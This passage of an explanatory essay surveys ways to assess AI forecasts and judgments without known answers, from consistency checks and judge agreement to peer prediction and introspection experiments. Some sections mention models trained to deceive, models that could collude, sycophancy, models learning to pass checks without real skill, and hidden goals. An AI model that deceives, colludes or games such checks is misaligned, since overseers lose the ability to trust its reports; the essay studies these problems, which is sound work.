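Adding more checks would not solve the problem, because they test only whether the answers fit some possible world, which may not be the real one. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

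Making a system more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini a related question and replaced its original answer with the bettor's. Four rounds using negated questions reduced the average negation loss from 0.036 to 0.004, but the loss on the conditional check rose from 0.062 to 0.131 and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Corrections based on paraphrased questions improved the Brier score to 0.175, and those based on expected evidence improved it to 0.173.

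A correction with a guaranteed profit can still reduce accuracy on the one question a user may care about, because the guarantee covers the total score on all the related questions. In the earlier example, the bettor lowered the event's probability from 0.5 to 0.45. If the event happens, that forecast has become worse, and the profit comes entirely from the better forecast for the event not happening.

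Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency more reliably than training for consistency improves accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a small Qwen3 model before and after training on the outcomes of past events. The training reduced the guaranteed loss by 67% on the consequence check and by 75% on a check of whether two events would both happen, but it made results on the negation check worse. If developers train directly for consistency, it may no longer be good evidence of accuracy, since a model could learn to pass the checks without learning anything about the world.

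### Questions that resolve in 2028

Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 consistency checks built from about 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Anyone can use the checks to score a model's consistency now, but its accuracy on the questions will remain unknown until they resolve.

The outcomes could show whether the link between consistency and accuracy extends beyond a few months. Researchers could check whether the models that were more consistent in forecasts recorded in 2024 had better Brier scores four years later. With only a few models, this would again be a weak test. Checking whether each model's contradictory answers were less accurate than its consistent ones would be more informative, because each model answered hundreds of questions. However, many of those questions may depend on the same elections or wars, and some conditional forecasts will never be scored because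 their conditions will not be met.

A positive result would support using consistency to compare four-year forecasts, but it would be weaker evidence for longer ones. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about daily share-price changes two, five and ten years ahead, and its inconsistency was almost the same at all three horizons (0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077). Similar consistency across horizons does not show that accuracy is also similar.

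### Do an AI's decisions fit its beliefs and values?

Consistency checks can also test advice. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of a system that decides which insurance claims need a specialist. A claim that looked routine may become expensive for unforeseeable reasons, so a bad result does not prove that the decision was bad. Helzner suggests also checking whether the system combined probabilities and preferences according to a stated standard.

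Suppose the accountant who is considering nursing rates life as a nurse at 10, staying in accounting at 7, and dropping out of the nursing course at 2. If the chance of finishing the course is $q$, retraining is better on average when

$$10q + 2(1-q) > 7,$$

or when $q$ is above 0.625. A system that puts this chance at 0.5 but still recommends retraining has contradicted itself. If it puts the chance at 0.8, its advice fits its forecast, but the forecast may be far too optimistic.

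Testers often don't know what values lie behind a system's choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) discusses a model that gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If a winning bet earns twice the stake, the average gain is 0.8 of the stake, since $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.8$. The refusal may be irrational, or the model may avoid gambling.

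In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models' decisions without assuming what the models value. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and recommends treatment for half of them. If 40% of that half have the disease and only 20% of the others do, the model must have used information that its stated probability left out. They found such gaps in medical diagnosis tasks, though only small ones for the strongest models. This test requires the true diagnoses. Another test, which can be run without them, checks whether, as the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are more useful if the patient is ill.

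Smolin and Wilder asked models for 16 different judgments or decisions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: kidney-disease screening, a hidden-role game, and social science experiments. They used some of the answers to infer a single number, the model's apparent belief, and then used that number to predict the others. This worked well for the most capable models but much less well for weaker ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly found that models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were roughly consistent with their stated chances of success. A user can therefore treat a strong model's stated probability as a fair guide to why it recommends something, though the probability may be wrong.

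Values can be inconsistent too. If a system prefers nursing to accounting, accounting to teaching and teaching to nursing, someone could keep it switching among the three and charge it a small fee each time. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes tests for beliefs, for preferences and for choices that combine them, since a system could have consistent beliefs and preferences and still combine them badly. Andrews stresses that a system could pass every test with terrible beliefs and values.

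A model that states consistent preferences in a questionnaire may not act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking of outcomes for each of seven models predicted about 94% of that model's choices between pairs, but it also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

Advice often depends on the user's values, which the system may have to guess. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models' estimates of how much a person would pay for various things. Someone who would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another should be willing to pay $20 to exchange the second for the first. The researchers concluded that no single set of values could faithfully reproduce the models' estimates. If a system's guesses about the accountant's values conflict in this way, its advice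 could depend on which question it used to infer them.

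## Agreement between independent judges

A tester can compare the answers of several judges, which may be people, medical tests or AI models. If the judges make mistakes independently, the tester can estimate how accurate each one is from how often they agree, even if nobody ever learns the right answers.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose three judges answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions. A and B give the same answer 74% of the time, A and C 70%, and B and C 65%. If judge $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

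$$\text{agreement} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

It helps to write each judge's skill as $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. The equation then becomes

$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = a_i a_j.$$

The three agreement rates therefore give

$$a_A a_B = 0.48, \quad a_A a_C = 0.40, \quad a_B a_C = 0.30.$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $a_A^2 = 0.64$, so $a_A = 0.8$. Then $a_B = 0.6$ and $a_C = 0.5$, so the judges' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 75%.

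Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 75%, so we have to assume the judges do better than chance. We also have to assume each judge is equally accurate when the right answer is yes and when it is no. Three judges who always answer yes would agree 100% of the time, and the calculation would put their accuracy at 100% even if yes were right only 60% of the time.

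The hardest assumption to justify is that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Among questions with the same right answer, A must be no more likely to be wrong where B is wrong than where B is right. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests this may roughly hold for advisers who have not communicated, or for algorithms with different designs or sources of information.

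Suppose that B and C learned from the same flawed source and are wrong together on 15% of the questions, instead of the 5% that independence would give. Each is still as accurate as before, but they now agree 85% of the time instead of 65%. The calculation gives very different results:

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
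| A | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| C | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The best judge now looks like the worst. Asking more questions would not fix this, and the data show no sign of the error, because the three wrong accuracy estimates fit the three agreement rates exactly.

A fourth judge would help, because four accuracies would then have to fit six agreement rates. But the rates would still fit perfectly if all the judges had learned from one textbook and made only independent slips in remembering it. The calculation would then give how often each judge matches the textbook, rather than how often the judge is right. If the textbook is wrong on 20% of the questions, a judge who matches it 90% of the time is right only $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of the time.

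### Medical tests without a reliable standard

Doctors often have to assess a test or a colleague without knowing for certain which patients are ill. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records without the true answers. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority answer, and uses it to estimate how often each observer makes each kind of mistake. It then improves the guess by giving more weight to the more reliable observers, and repeats the process until the estimates stabilize. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* illustrates the method with anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health.

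Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, found that two tests are enough to estimate both tests' error rates if doctors apply them to two populations where the disease is not equally common. The six unknowns are each test's rates of missed cases and false alarms, and the share of sick people in each population. The two results sort each population into four groups, whose sizes provide three independent figures, or six in all, matching the number of unknowns. As *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains, the method also requires that each test work equally well in both populations and that the tests' errors be independent given whether the animal or person has the disease.

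This last assumption often fails for medical tests. Two tests may measure the same biomarker, or all the tests may tend to miss mild cases, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the accuracy estimates but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth.

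### Paying forecasters to predict another panel

Organisers can also use agreement as an incentive. Forecasting contests normally award prizes based on the outcome, so they need another basis when nobody will observe it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, including Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, 2021) proposes splitting skilled forecasters into two panels that cannot communicate, and paying each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other panel's median.

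An experiment in June 2021 compared three ways of awarding prizes for forecasts, using questions with observable outcomes. In the experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten figures for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases in India, the oil price and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each competing for five $100 prizes. The prizes depended on the outcomes in the first group, on how close people came to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters in the second, and on a lottery in the third.

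| What decided the prize | Error of the central forecast | Error across the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

These are median errors on a scale that sets the lottery group's average to zero, so lower is better. The first two groups were about equally accurate in their central forecasts (p = 0.40). The group scored on outcomes did slightly better when the researchers also counted the forecasters' estimates of how high or low each figure might be (p = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the lottery group.

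However, the 17 superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the outcomes, so people who tried to match them were trying to match a panel with a direct incentive to be right. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when two panels are scored only against each other.

Karger and colleagues used that arrangement in summer 2020. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year without a sudden change of policy and under each of 13 options, which comprised eleven single policies and two packages. The teams ranked the options similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They estimated that a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would prevent the most deaths, over 40,000 in 2020. They ranked a $20 billion prize for a vaccine last.

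Nobody can check these counterfactual estimates directly, but later studies of similar policies partly support the ranking. They agree that banning only large gatherings had little effect, but several found weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, which the forecasters had ranked first among the single policies. The orders in those studies were often looser than the one the forecasters considered.

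The forecast without a policy change is easier to check. The forecasters' median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Pooling the two teams' forecasts did not remove these errors. The estimated benefits of the policies could still be accurate, because an error that equally affects the forecasts with and without a policy change disappears when we subtract one from the other.

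### Is the truth the natural meeting point?

Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters who cannot communicate will aim for the truth, because it is the best guide to what other careful forecasters will say. In their example, three people win a prize if they give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers can be stable, since nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does serious modelling, and that serious modelling leads everyone to the same answer, only 500 million remains stable.

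This argument deals with laziness but not with conventional wisdom that careful people share. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, note that simply paying people to agree brings out only what is common knowledge. Suppose public evidence suggests a probability of 20%, but a forecaster has found a neglected article that raises it to 60%. If the forecaster sees a 30% chance that the other panel has also taken the article into account, the report that earns the most on average is

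$$0.3 \times 60\% + 0.7 \times 20\% = 32\%.$$

Karger and colleagues respond that large teams will rarely miss useful evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody does is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. But people who use the same search engines and read the same languages do not search independently. The person who finds the article must also convince enough of the team to move its median.

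Judges who are paid for agreeing with each other can plausibly converge on the truth when the evidence is public and competent people interpret it the same way. If they share a mistaken view, they are paid for repeating it. Under such a scheme, someone who realised in 2022 that superforecasters were underestimating AI progress would have earned more by matching their low probabilities than by correcting them. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the average difference was only 15%.

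*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for forecasts of existential risk. Shared mistakes are a particular danger in these forecasts, because an outcome that could reveal them may be decades away.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method that can reward people for holding a minority opinion. Everyone answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*).

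Suppose 100 people say whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty say yes, and they expect 90% of people to say yes. The other forty know the capital is Canberra but also know the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is 82% for yes and 18% for no. Since 40% actually say no, more than the predicted 18%, "no" is the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it is correct even though most people said yes.

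If a person gives answer $k$, the score is

$$\ln\frac{x_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{x_j},$$

where $x_j$ is the share of people who gave answer $j$, $y_j$ is the person's own prediction of that share, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for $k$. The first term rewards surprisingly common answers. In the example it is 0.95 for "no" and −0.30 for "yes". The second term rewards good predictions. It is −0.02 for the people who said no and −0.31 for those who said yes, where a perfect prediction would score 0.

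Answering honestly is a good strategy because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who holds an opinion therefore expects it to be more common than the average prediction suggests. If the group is very large and everyone else answers honestly, nobody can expect to gain by lying. This guarantee assumes that people start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, update them rationally, and make different predictions when they hold different opinions.

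The guarantee covers only whether people answer honestly, so the surprisingly popular answer can still be false. Suppose instead that forty people believe a false rumour and know that they are in the minority, while the other sixty have hardly heard of it. The numbers could be exactly the same as in the Sydney example, and the rumour would be surprisingly popular. Picking the surprisingly popular answer works when the people who know the truth predict the others' wrong answers better than the others predict their correct ones.

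### Markets that settle themselves

Prediction markets usually pay people according to what happens. Srinivasan and colleagues designed a self-resolving market that uses the last forecast instead. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing, so nobody knows who will be last.

A participant who changes the market's probability from $q_{\text{old}}$ to $q_{\text{new}}$ earns

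$$r\ln\frac{q_{\text{new}}}{q_{\text{old}}} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_{\text{new}}}{1-q_{\text{old}}},$$

where $r$ is the final forecast. Someone who raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.6 earns about 0.16 if the market closes at 0.7 and loses 0.16 if it closes at 0.3. The last few participants receive a flat fee instead, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster. Earlier participants have less influence, since many people with information of their own come after them.

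Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that each person earns the most by being honest if everyone else is. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody changes the market or earns anything, so this design gives people less reason to settle on a lazy answer than simply paying for agreement does. The proof assumes that participants are rational, share the same starting beliefs, and each have some information that is independent of the others' given the truth. In another possible equilibrium, everybody swaps yes and no, though this seems unlikely in practice.

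The paper reports no experiment and calls for empirical tests. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of settling an ordinary market at its own final price, because the market would then be a bubble, with prices tied to no real outcome. The review describes a market that correctly predicted 75% of the results when scientists repeated earlier studies. The organisers paid out on the final prices because the repetitions took too long. But the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results, so their success is not evidence that a self-resolving market works.

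### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

AI models can judge claims quickly and cheaply, but models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

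*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The study concludes from this that the group collectively knew the answers, but 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

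Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. They used the same formula for correlated errors as in the discussion of forecasts to calculate how many independent judges each group was worth. These are their results on 400 pairs of responses:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority accuracy |
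|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models came from different companies but were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding the small models to the six stronger ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, but the majority vote of the three strongest models was still the most accurate. Greater independence therefore does not always make up for lower accuracy.

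Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong on 3% of the pairs, independent judges who were really 95% accurate would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation for their small models, which make many errors of their own. Wrong labels matter more for strong models because they make fewer errors.

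Forecasts from different models also tend to miss in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from other research. A high correlation can also occur without a shared misconception. For example, two forecasters who correctly give every toss of a fair coin a probability of 0.5 have perfectly correlated errors.

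### Peer prediction for language models

Peer prediction is the general name for methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that score people's answers against other people's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. They scored a model's answer $A$ by how much it helped a third model predict another model's answer $B$:

$$\log P(B \mid A) - \log P(B).$$

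The idea is that someone who understands a tricky question can often guess where others will go wrong, while a poor answer reveals less about what a better-informed person would say.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The predicting model had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on direct verdicts from a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In separate tests, judges that gave direct verdicts did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked against models over 100 times the size of the predicting model.

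A weak model can thus help to detect lies that it could not recognise by itself. But only one of the four models supplying answers in the training experiment had instructions to deceive. Qiu and colleagues' theorems show that a model cannot expect to gain much by being the only one to lie. The theorems don't cover models that collude, and a shared misconception could mislead honest models in the same way.

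Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. They took many answers to a true-or-false question from the same model, along with a prediction of how the other answers would split, and rewarded the answers according to Prelec's score. The model changed 23% of its answers under pressure from the user before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training never used the correct answers.

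Here all the "respondents" are the same model, so they share all its systematic errors. The training helped because the model could often produce the right answer but gave one the user would prefer instead. That is no reason to expect improvement on questions the model would get wrong regardless of what the user preferred.

### How much a unanimous answer is worth

Suppose three models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, a unanimous answer would be right 99.9% of the time. If half of each model's errors come from questions that mislead all three, a unanimous answer is right only about 94% of the time. Adding more similar models cannot make the majority right more than 95% of the time, because 5% of the questions mislead them all.

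Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent nine models from seven families were as judges. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. On 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Weighting the models by Dawid and Skene's method or by their known accuracy closed at most 11% of this gap.

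Still, agreement helped identify the more reliable answers. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with about 63% of the rest. A user could reasonably have sent the disputed items to a person first, but would have been wrong to treat the unanimous ones as certain.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with trusted answers to measure how often models are wrong on the same questions, before relying on their agreement elsewhere. The measurement applies to new questions only if the models share mistakes to a similar degree there. For a disputed theory of punishment or a forecast for 2040, there may be no similar questions with trusted answers, and even nine models that all agree could be repeating one mistake.

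## Experiments where the researchers know the hidden answer

Questions with trusted answers can show how often a group of judges makes the same mistakes, and experiments with known answers can test other methods too. Researchers set up a case where they know or control the truth, hide it from the system or its judges, and measure how often a method finds it. They then argue that the method will work about as well where nobody knows the truth. For example, Zhang and Stadie tested their leakage checks by planting the outcomes of past questions in a model's training text.

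The measurement is usually straightforward, but applying the result to other cases is harder to justify because their answers are missing.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession if the opposition wins the next election. A causal forecast gives the probability of a recession if something made the opposition win while everything else up to the election stayed the same. Astral Codex Ten explains that the two forecasts can differ because a bad economy may help a party win and then continue after the election.

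Suppose the economy before the election is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the winner has no effect on it.

| Economy before the election | Chance that the opposition wins | Chance of a later recession |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 70% |
| Strong | 20% | 20% |

If the opposition wins, there is an 80% chance that the economy was weak, so the conditional forecast is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 60\%$. If it loses, the same calculation gives 30%. The causal forecast is $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 45\%$ whoever wins, but a voter who saw only the conditional forecasts could wrongly conclude that the opposition doubles the risk of a recession.

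In general, if $X$ is the victory, $Y$ the recession and $z$ the earlier state of the economy, the causal forecast is

$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z),$$

provided that $z$ includes everything that influences both the election and the later economy. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that AI systems could build causal forecasts in this way from many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but affordable for software. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knew of no studies of how well it works.

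AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them around 2025. Its experts expected gradual improvement, but in 2026 they still thought AI was worse at these questions than top superforecasters. Anyone can score a conditional forecast if its condition comes true, but a causal forecast about a single election compares two possible histories, only one of which will happen.

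### Replaying a game with one thing changed

In Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, rival civilizations build cities, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. Researchers can save a game, change one thing in a copy and let both versions continue. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used the game to test AI forecasters. Each model read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast its state 30 to 210 turns later. The researchers also asked about facts stated in the report. The nine models they examined most closely made very few mistakes on these questions, so misreading cannot explain much of their forecasting error.

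These models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 at the shortest horizon to 0.264 at the longest, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. They also underestimated disasters. Lee and colleagues cite a companion paper, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), in which about half of the civilizations' treasuries at the two longest horizons ended below a level that the forecasts gave them only a 10% chance of falling below.

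For causal forecasts, Lee and colleagues ran two small pilots. In one they changed a civilization's government to a republic, and in the other they gave it 500 gold. When told about the change, all nine models made forecasts that were slightly closer, on average, to what happened in the edited game. This improvement doesn't show that the forecasts were good. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.169 on ordinary forecasts, 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 when the condition was the new republic. The model therefore responded to the change itself rather than to the word "if", but its forecasts after the change were much worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

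Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test on newer models, with 475 game worlds and eleven kinds of change, such as altering a civilization's money or its attitude to a neighbour. Let $d$ be the real effect of a change and $\hat{d}$ the effect that a model predicts. Their score for the size of effects is

$$1 - \frac{\sum |\hat{d} - d|}{\sum |d|}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 cities and a model predicts 25, the model scores −0.5 despite getting the direction right. The table compares this score with one for plain forecasts, where 0 means no better than extending the current trend, and one for direction, where 0 means no better than chance.

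| Model | Plain forecasts | Direction of effect | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated upper limit | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of changes better than chance, but all eleven got negative scores on size, meaning that they did worse than a forecast of no change. They overreacted, and changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo edit, which had little or no relevant effect, as after a real one. The game's randomness cannot explain the negative scores, because it also affects the forecast of no change. Missing knowledge was much of the problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached a positive score when it had tools and a manual of the game's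 rules and typical patterns.

A model's record on plain forecasts is some guide to how well it estimates causal effects. Across the eleven models, scores for plain forecasts and for size of effect have a correlation of about 0.7. But GLM-5.3, which led on plain forecasts, gave estimates of effects that were worse than assuming no effect.

Scores in the game also correlate with real-world forecasting performance. Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with three public leaderboards, though each comparison had only four to six models. With 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 with ForecastBench's dataset questions. General ability may explain much of this relationship, because the game scores had similar correlations with indexes of general ability (0.76 and 0.48). The leaderboards also score plain forecasts, so we can't tell from these correlations whether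 causal skill carries over from the game.

Alexander argues that the gaps between plain, conditional and causal forecasting might be similar in Freeciv and the real world, even though the real world is harder to predict. This is plausible but untested. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, whereas voters and governments can change their behaviour in response to a policy or even to a forecast about it.

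### Help from a stronger model

Researchers can also use known answers to test whether people benefit from an AI system that knows more than they do. They give non-experts questions that experts can answer, then compare how well the people do alone, the AI does alone, and the two do together. Suppose the AI is right on 80 questions out of 100. If people using it also get 80 right, they may just be copying its answers. If they get 88 right, they must have corrected some of its mistakes, for example by correcting 12 of the 20 and wrongly rejecting 4 of its right answers.

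The number of mistakes caught in these experiments may not carry over to questions that no expert can answer, where it matters most. When experts know the answer, a non-expert can often find a textbook that exposes the AI's mistake, but on an open research question the AI may make mistakes that experts would make too.

Li and colleagues ran a version of this test with a weaker AI model in place of the non-expert. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next played Freeciv and revised its plans, either by itself or with advice from another model. Its score over the next 20 turns averaged 1.40 points higher with advice from GPT-5.6 Sol than when it reviewed its own plan, and 1.28 points higher with advice from Claude Opus 5. With advice from Kimi K3, its score averaged 0.66 points lower, although Kimi K3 was the best of the four advisers at plain forecasting. In one game, Opus 5 identified that the player had treated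 a possible loss as certain, and its advice saved two cities. The result shows that a good forecaster can give bad advice, but with only four advisers, it is weak evidence about which skills make advice useful.

Training raises a similar problem because developers can reward a model only for answers that someone can check, so they need skills learned on easy questions to carry over to hard ones. Researchers can test this by training a model on easy questions and scoring it on hard ones whose answers they have held back. Turtel and colleagues trained a forecasting model on questions from news articles, and it also improved on Metaculus questions. That result does not show whether the skill extends to much harder questions or to forecasts years ahead.

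A stronger test would use several levels of difficulty. If a model trained on the easiest level improved almost as much on the fourth level as on the second, researchers would have some reason to expect an improvement on a fifth level whose answers nobody knows. If the improvement shrank at each level, they should expect little or none. But somebody has already managed to answer even the hardest questions in such a test.

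### Asking a model about its own internal states

People also ask AI systems about themselves, such as whether they are sure of an answer or have a reason they have not mentioned. Normally nobody can check the reply. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran experiments at Anthropic that created internal states the researchers could check.

As a language model processes text, it computes patterns of numbers called activations. To get a pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations in a new conversation, told the model that researchers could plant thoughts in it, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

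A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a planted thought and named the right concept. The report also had to come before the model mentioned the concept, because it could otherwise have inferred the thought from its own text. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported a planted thought.

A success rate of 20% makes the absence of a report weak evidence. If researchers plant a thought in half of the trials and the model does not correctly report one, there is still about a 44% chance that a thought is there. A positive report is much better evidence, but how much better depends on how common the state is. A record of no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a positive report would be right about 87% of the time if half of the trials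 contained a planted thought. If only one conversation in a hundred contained one, it would be right with probability

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.2}{0.01 \times 0.2 + 0.99 \times 0.03} \approx 6\%.$$

Lindsey tested whether the planted pattern simply made the model more likely to say yes. The pattern did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no. The pattern might also have made the model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to have noticed a thought would have given it a way to do so. When the instructions let the model talk about any concept if it noticed nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

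Other objections are harder to answer. The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with a planted pattern and 20% without one, and only 2 of the 50 answers with a pattern suggested that it had noticed the concept. The next model's reports could also be much less reliable, because training affects them. Some versions of the Claude models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported thoughts that nobody had planted. Lindsey also cautions that the mechanism may be shallow and that the models may invent their descriptions of how a thought felt.

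In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the pattern for bread in the model's activations before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its explanation depended on its internal state but was false, because Lindsey had written the word.

A planted word is very different from the things people most want to know about, such as whether a model has a hidden goal. If researchers cannot identify such a goal independently, they cannot plant it or check reports of it in the same way.

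### What must be similar

A success rate measured on known cases applies to unknown ones only if both are difficult in the same ways. Often they are not, because of how researchers come to know the answers. Experts can usually settle a question when there is good evidence, and a model's training data may have covered that evidence. If researchers plant the mistakes themselves, they may choose ones that are easy to imagine. A method that finds 90% of planted mistakes could find a much smaller share of natural ones.

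Researchers can test part of this step by moving from one known case to another. Li and colleagues also tested the models in games with different rules, maps and levels of difficulty. In the standard games, between 17% and 35% of the predictions that got the direction right were more than twice the real effect, depending on the model. In the unfamiliar games, the share reached 44%. A method that gets worse after such a small move is unlikely to work after a larger one. If it does just as well, that is encouraging, but the researchers still knew the answers in both cases.

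### When a model suspects a test

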